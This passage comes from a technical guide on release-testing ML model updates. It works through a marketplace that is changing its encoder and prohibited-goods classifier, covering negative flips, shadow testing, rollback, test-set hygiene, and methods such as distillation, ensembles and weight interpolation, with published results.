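Sift flags a threshold only if the whole confidence interval for this change lies outside an acceptable range. This avoids false alarms, but a small customer with few transactions has a wide interval, so Sift could miss a large change. Sift also runs the two models on different transactions. Scoring the same transactions with both models would give narrower intervals and show which transactions crossed the threshold.

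For step 4, Breck and colleagues suggest two limits for each important subgroup, such as an error rate below 5% and a rise of less than 1% since the last release. They also recommend looser limits for detecting slow decline over many versions and tighter ones for detecting a sudden drop from the previous version. The marketplace also needs separate limits for negative flips and for overall accuracy.

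Changed predictions should be counted separately for rare classes, such as prohibited goods in the marketplace. In the three most imbalanced chemistry datasets that Prastalo and Jablonka studied, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as likely to change after retraining as those for the common class.

Step 5 addresses the recipe question. A candidate that exceeds a limit on harm to users fails whatever the reruns show.

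### Testing on live traffic

Test data is always older than the inputs a model will receive after release. Shadow testing reduces this gap by sending live inputs to both versions while users see only the old version's results. Uber uses shadow testing for more than 75% of its critical online machine learning applications, according to its *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025).

Shadow testing measures churn immediately, but finding the negative flips requires labels. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues note in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) that live comparisons often require people to judge the cases where two models disagree, so unnecessary churn makes each launch more expensive. For search, the marketplace also has to re-embed its listings before it can shadow-test the results properly.

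Uber's automatic form of shadow testing mainly checks for shifts in the distribution of predictions. This would miss a new classifier that flags different listings but the same number of them, so the marketplace should compare the two versions' outputs listing by listing.

A gradual release then gives the new version a small share of traffic and increases it if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal basic incompatibilities, such as a new model that needs an operation the older production software lacks. Many of the teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed released models this way, usually because their tools made it easy. One team without such tools tried it once and found it so painful that it said it would never try again.

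Uber automatically restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits, but a silent regression would not exceed any of them. The marketplace could also track appeals from sellers whose listings it blocked, although nobody appeals when a prohibited listing is allowed.

Small effects also take many users to detect. In a post on automated releases of app features, Uber estimates that for a metric averaging around 0.8, ruling out a 3% regression with 90% confidence takes about 18,000 users. The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so ruling out a 0.3% regression would take about 1.8 million. A problem confined to one small category may change the overall metric only slightly, so a gradual release is a poor way to find it.

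Rolling back to an old encoder means restoring its index and the matching classifier weights at the same time. The old index also needs the listings posted since the switch, so the company must keep embedding new listings with both versions until it is sure of the new one. Breck and colleagues recommend practising rollbacks under normal conditions.

Automatic clean-up can remove the earlier model version a team needs if a new release fails. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes a process that retires models left unused for longer than a period their owners set. A team with a similar process has to exempt the version it may need to restore.

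### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The marketplace tests a candidate on 10,000 labelled listings and compares it with four same-recipe reruns. An engineer reading the negative flips notices many listings for goods whose sale is legally restricted, such as knives and medicines. The test set contains 500 such listings.

| Negative flips | Candidate | Four reruns |
|---|---|---|
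| All 10,000 listings | 300 (3.0%) | 290–320 (2.9–3.2%) |
| 500 legally restricted listings | 45 (9%) | 15–20 (3–4%) |
| Other 9,500 listings | 255 (2.7%) | 270–305 (2.8–3.2%) |

The overall rate looks ordinary because the other listings had slightly fewer flips, which offset the extra 25 to 30 among the restricted ones. The candidate would pass a test that used only the overall rate.

If the team had already set a limit of 5% for restricted goods, the candidate would fail, because the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 7% to 12%. But the team chose this subgroup because it looked bad, which makes the 9% harder to interpret. Some category will have the highest rate by chance even if the true rates are all the same. For example, if the 10,000 listings formed 20 groups of 500, each with a true rate of 3%, the worst group would typically show about 4.5%.

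Selection of this kind is unlikely to turn a rate of 3% into 9% if the flips are independent, but they may not be. If 30 of the 45 came from one seller who had posted the same kitchen knife 30 times, the other 470 listings would have a rate of only 3.2%. The engineer might also have defined the subgroup to fit the flips, for example by including medicines but leaving out alcohol because its listings had not changed.

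The team should hold the release and collect fresh data. Waiting does little harm because the old version still works, whereas releasing the candidate could let through illegal sales. The team writes down a definition of restricted goods and keeps the 5% limit. It then draws 1,000 new restricted listings, at most one per seller, runs both versions on them, and labels the listings where the two disagree.

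If the candidate has 80 negative flips, the rate is 8% with an interval of 6.5% to 9.8%, and the team rejects it. If it has 36, the rate is 3.6% with an interval of 2.6% to 4.9%, and it passes. The team can't add the original 500 listings to either calculation, because the bad result on those listings prompted the new test.

Four reruns are too few to show whether the new training data or an unlucky seed caused a confirmed regression, but the company doesn't need to know the cause to reject the candidate.

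### Keeping the reference set useful

A reference set becomes less representative as sellers list new products and shoppers use new words. Laws also change, so a listing that was once permitted may now be banned. Breck and colleagues suggest having people regularly label logged live inputs and keeping some of them for testing. The marketplace could keep an old core set for long-term comparisons and add a dated batch every month. When it adds items or corrects labels, it has to rerun the old version on the revised set.

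Test items can also leak into training. If engineers add every failed test listing to the training data, the next encoder may pass by memorising those listings while still getting similar ones wrong. Near-duplicates split between the training and test sets have the same effect, so all of a seller's listings should go into the same set. Repeatedly choosing the candidate with the best test score also leaks information about the test set, though less obviously. Engineers can guard against this by hiding part of the test set and using it only for final decisions.

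The team needs enough extra listings from each rare category for the results to be informative. Even if it tested 50 veterinary medicine listings and found no negative flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The team can check the disagreements from shadow testing for categories it forgot.

Teams can also overlook whole groups of users. Breck and colleagues interviewed one team that ran a global service and had no way of noticing poor predictions confined to one country. A speech team thought its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers", but reconsidered when asked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

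A large set of tests is expensive to run after every minor change. Huo and colleagues suggest running a small set whenever the production software changes and the full set at scheduled releases.

### Deciding which regressions are acceptable

The encoder team can count negative flips but may not know how much harm they cause. The company's legal and safety staff are better able to set a limit for prohibited goods, and the search team can judge how much change shoppers will tolerate. They need to agree on these limits before seeing the results.

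A problem can go unnoticed when one team relies on another to catch it. Several of the groups that Breck and colleagues interviewed assumed that a larger team supplying their data or running their service would notice any problem. The larger team may have different requirements, or may miss a small system's errors among its own. Every downstream system therefore needs a named owner who can block a release.

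A new version also affects people outside the company. When Sift expects a disruptive change, it either adjusts the new scores to limit the shift, or warns the customer, recommends new thresholds and tries to explain the cause. A marketplace that licensed its embeddings to other firms could do the same. Individual sellers can't test the classifier themselves, so whoever sets the limits has to consider the harm of wrongly blocking them.

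Breck and colleagues recommend that an automated system approve or veto each model before it receives traffic. Automation makes the agreed limits hard to ignore under deadline pressure. Someone may still have good reason to override a veto, for example to stop a new kind of fraud quickly, but the company should record who overrode it and why.

### Quick remedies

The marketplace could use the new encoder only for search and keep the old one for the prohibited-goods classifier, but it would then have to run both. Retraining the classifier or moving its threshold may be enough if the new embeddings still contain the information it needs. Adapters and selective fallback to the old model are other stopgaps. For search, Irankhah and Arif mention rank fusion, which combines results from two systems even if they use different models.

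*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that lets a model decline to answer questions about images. The threshold for declining is set on held-out images to limit how many previously correct answers are lost. The marketplace could similarly send doubtful listings to a moderator.

### Distillation from the old model

If these remedies don't suffice, the team can train a new candidate that is less likely to flip. Distillation trains one model partly on the outputs of another, here the old version. Suppose a training listing has the correct label y, written as a probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If g is the old model's vector of predicted probabilities, the new model learns to predict the mixture

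target = λy + (1 − λ)g

With λ = 1, this is ordinary training. A smaller λ keeps the new model closer to the old one.

Jiang and colleagues showed that this simple method is equivalent to minimising the loss subject to a limit on churn. The argument is short for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let p be the true class probabilities for an input and h the new model's predictions. The expected loss is −Σ pᵢ log hᵢ. A penalty of strength μ for differing from the old model adds −μ Σ gᵢ log hᵢ, apart from a constant. The sum is

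−(1 + μ) Σ [(pᵢ + μgᵢ) / (1 + μ)] log hᵢ

This is the ordinary loss with p replaced by the mixture λp + (1 − λ)g, where λ = 1/(1 + μ), so the best predictions equal that mixture. "Churn" here means a difference in predicted probabilities, so the team still has to count the decisions that change. Jiang and colleagues suggest training models with several values of λ and choosing the model with the lowest loss among those that meet the churn limit.

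In their experiments on BERT, Xie and colleagues applied the distillation penalty more selectively, adding it only for training examples on which the new model was currently making a negative flip. They compared this with an ensemble of five new models that vote on each answer. The table shows the average negative flip rate over seven language tasks, with the reduction in brackets.

| Update from BERT-base to | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation | Ensemble of five |
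|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, new seed | 4.31% | 2.99% (30.6%) | 1.90% (55.9%) |
| BERT-large | 4.57% | 2.91% (36.3%) | 3.63% (20.6%) |

Average accuracy also rose in all four cases, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that ensembles work better when the old and new models have the same design, and distillation works better when the designs differ.

Distillation's advantage over the ensemble when the new model is larger comes from one small task, RTE. There, distillation reduced the negative flip rate for BERT-large from 12.27% to 5.42%, while the ensemble reduced it only to 10.83%. On the other six tasks, the rate averaged 2.5% with distillation and 2.4% with the ensemble, so the evidence doesn't show a general advantage.

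The overall rate of negative flips can also fall while some subgroups get worse. In CheckList tests of BERT-large with one seed, distillation reduced negative flips from 42.3% to zero on synonyms but raised them from 12.5% to 99.9% on a paraphrase test. A candidate trained with any of these methods therefore needs the full release test, including the subgroups that its predecessor passed.

### Ensembles and weight interpolation

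An ensemble reduces flips because voting cancels out the peculiarities of individual training runs. Its main drawback is that an ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation per prediction. Xie and colleagues tried to avoid this by training 20 models and choosing the one that caused the fewest negative flips relative to the other 19. On unused test items from the paraphrase task MRPC, the chosen model had a negative flip rate of 2.79% for BERT-base, compared with 4.30% for a typical single model and 3.08% for an ensemble. For BERT-large, the rates were 4.24%, 5.37% and 3.64% respectively.

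In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) combine the old and new models into one by averaging their weights:

combined weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

A larger α reduces negative flips but eventually loses the new model's improvements. The team can choose α after training by testing several values, and the combined model takes no more computation to run than either original model.

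The new model must be fine-tuned from the old one for this method to work, because two models trained separately may perform equally well with very different weights, and mixing their weights can produce a model that is bad at the task. Schumann and colleagues tested the method on three text classification tasks after adding new training examples. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate.

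| Task | New model trained from the original pre-trained model | New model fine-tuned from the old one | Interpolated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a virtual assistant | 83.4% / 3.3% | 83.2% / 2.8% | 83.4% / 1.4% |
| Banking questions | 86.2% / 3.0% | 86.3% / 1.6% | 85.5% / 0.8% |
| News topics | 88.0% / 3.4% | 88.3% / 2.4% | 88.0% / 1.5% |

Starting from the old model gave part of the benefit, especially on banking questions. Interpolation then roughly halved the remaining flips on the first two tasks. On banking questions, the interpolated model's accuracy was 0.8 points below the fine-tuned model's. Schumann and colleagues treat the two accuracies as equivalent because their confidence intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a real loss.

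Interpolation didn't help when the update added a fourth news topic. The negative flip rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for a model trained without the old weights. The old model had never seen the new topic, so moving the new model towards the old weights soon destroyed its ability to recognise that topic.

### Adding categories without losing the old ones

New categories make regressions more likely because they compete with the existing ones. If the marketplace adds "air fryers", some listings it used to file correctly under "ovens" may move to the new category. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* addresses this by protecting the margin, which is the raw score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other.

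During training, the method adds a fixed bonus k to the raw scores of all new categories, so the network has to learn to give old categories higher scores when they are correct. The bonus is removed after training, but the old categories keep their wider margins. To keep accuracy on the new categories from falling too much, the method also distils from two models, the old version and a separately trained new one, and gives extra weight to the examples that each model gets right.

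In the main experiments, the old image classifier was trained on half of the categories and the new one on all of them. The table shows negative flips as a share of test images from the old classifier's categories.

| Data and new model | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Margin-preserving training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, same design | 14.04% | 10.56% | 9.26% |
| ImageNet, same design | 9.15% | 7.24% | 6.09% |
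| ImageNet, larger network | 6.14% | 4.27% | 3.79% |

This improvement can come with more errors on the new categories. On ImageNet with the same design, the error rate over all categories hardly changed, from 32.88% to 32.76%, while the rate for old categories fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since each half of the categories has the same number of test images, the error rate for new categories must have risen from about 37.4% to 40.8%. With the larger network, it rose only from 30.4% to 30.7%, so extra capacity may reduce this trade-off.

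### Making predictions less dependent on the training sample

The methods above compare a new model with a particular old one. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) instead tried to make any two retrainings agree. They found that averaging models trained on the same data didn't reliably reduce churn. This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues' results with ensembles, but Xie and colleagues kept the training data the same, whereas Prastalo and Jablonka's models saw different samples of it. A monthly update at the marketplace changes both the seed and the data.

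A method called twin-bootstrap trains two networks together on different random samples of the training data. Besides the usual loss, it penalises the networks for giving different predictions on the same example. It then averages their predictions to produce the final one. On a dataset of drug-like molecules, this reduced churn between retrainings from 16.1% to 5.7%. Across nine chemistry datasets, the median churn was 45% lower than with two networks trained on different samples without the penalty. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points compared with ordinary training.

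The penalty strength that worked for small networks lowered accuracy by 11–18 points with a pre-trained chemistry model and by 26 points with a pre-trained image model. A penalty 30 times weaker preserved accuracy and still reduced churn. A team that fine-tunes a pre-trained encoder therefore can't copy the published value.

Retraining the model once more also helps identify fragile predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test items by how much two retrained models' predictions differed. Reviewing the top 30% would have caught 48–83% of the changes seen across ten retrainings. The marketplace could have moderators start with the listings whose predictions differ most.

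### What carries over to encoders

These experiments measured the predictions of complete classifiers, so they don't show how well the methods would protect search results or a separate classifier that takes the encoder's embeddings as input.

The closest evidence is another experiment by Xie and colleagues, who penalised the distance between the old and new sentence embeddings instead of the difference between predicted probabilities. When the embeddings lay in different spaces, they first applied a linear map. For the update to BERT-large on MRPC, this reduced negative flips from 5.88% to 2.21%, about the same as the 2.45% from distilling probabilities. When only the seed changed, it did worse than distillation, with 3.19% against 1.72%. The test set had only about 400 items. An encoder team could use a similar penalty, but because of the linear map, even success wouldn't make the new vectors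 compatible with the old index.

### Does staying close to the old model preserve its errors?

A new model trained to imitate the old one can learn its mistakes. Suppose a training listing is labelled prohibited, correctly, but the old classifier gave that label a probability of only 10%. If the label has weight λ = 0.5, the distillation target is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%, which still favours the correct label. With λ = 0.4, the target falls to 46%, so the new model learns to let the listing through.

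Selective distillation is one reply to this objection. Yan and colleagues gave more weight to examples that the old model had got right, and margin-preserving training uses the same idea. Xie and colleagues applied the penalty only to examples that the old model got right and the new model got wrong. They also tried applying it wherever the old model gave the correct class a higher probability than the new one did. Of the options they tested, this one reduced flips the most without lowering accuracy.

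Jiang and colleagues warn that ignoring the old model wherever it disagrees with the label can also do harm. Some inputs are ambiguous, so their labels depend partly on chance. If four in ten moderators would prohibit a certain kind of listing, an old model that predicts a 40% chance of prohibition is exactly right, even when the moderator who labeled the listing chose "prohibited". Using the old model's prediction only when the label agrees would bias the new model. In their experiments, ordinary distillation did considerably better than an earlier method that used the old model selectively in this way.

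Selective distillation is safer when the labels are reliable and the old model is known to fail on certain kinds of input. If the labels are noisy and the old model's probabilities are accurate, distilling all its predictions makes better use of what it learned. The marketplace might distill all the old classifier's predictions for ordinary categories, but use only the labels for prohibited goods that the classifier often missed.

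The release test can show whether a candidate imitates the old version too closely. As Prastalo and Jablonka point out, a model that is consistently wrong has the same low churn as one that is consistently right. The team should therefore keep a list of the old version's known errors and count how many each candidate corrects. If distillation lowers the negative flip rate from 3% to 2% but also lowers the positive flip rate from 5% to 3%, the gain in accuracy falls from two points to one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which listings become wrong and which are corrected.
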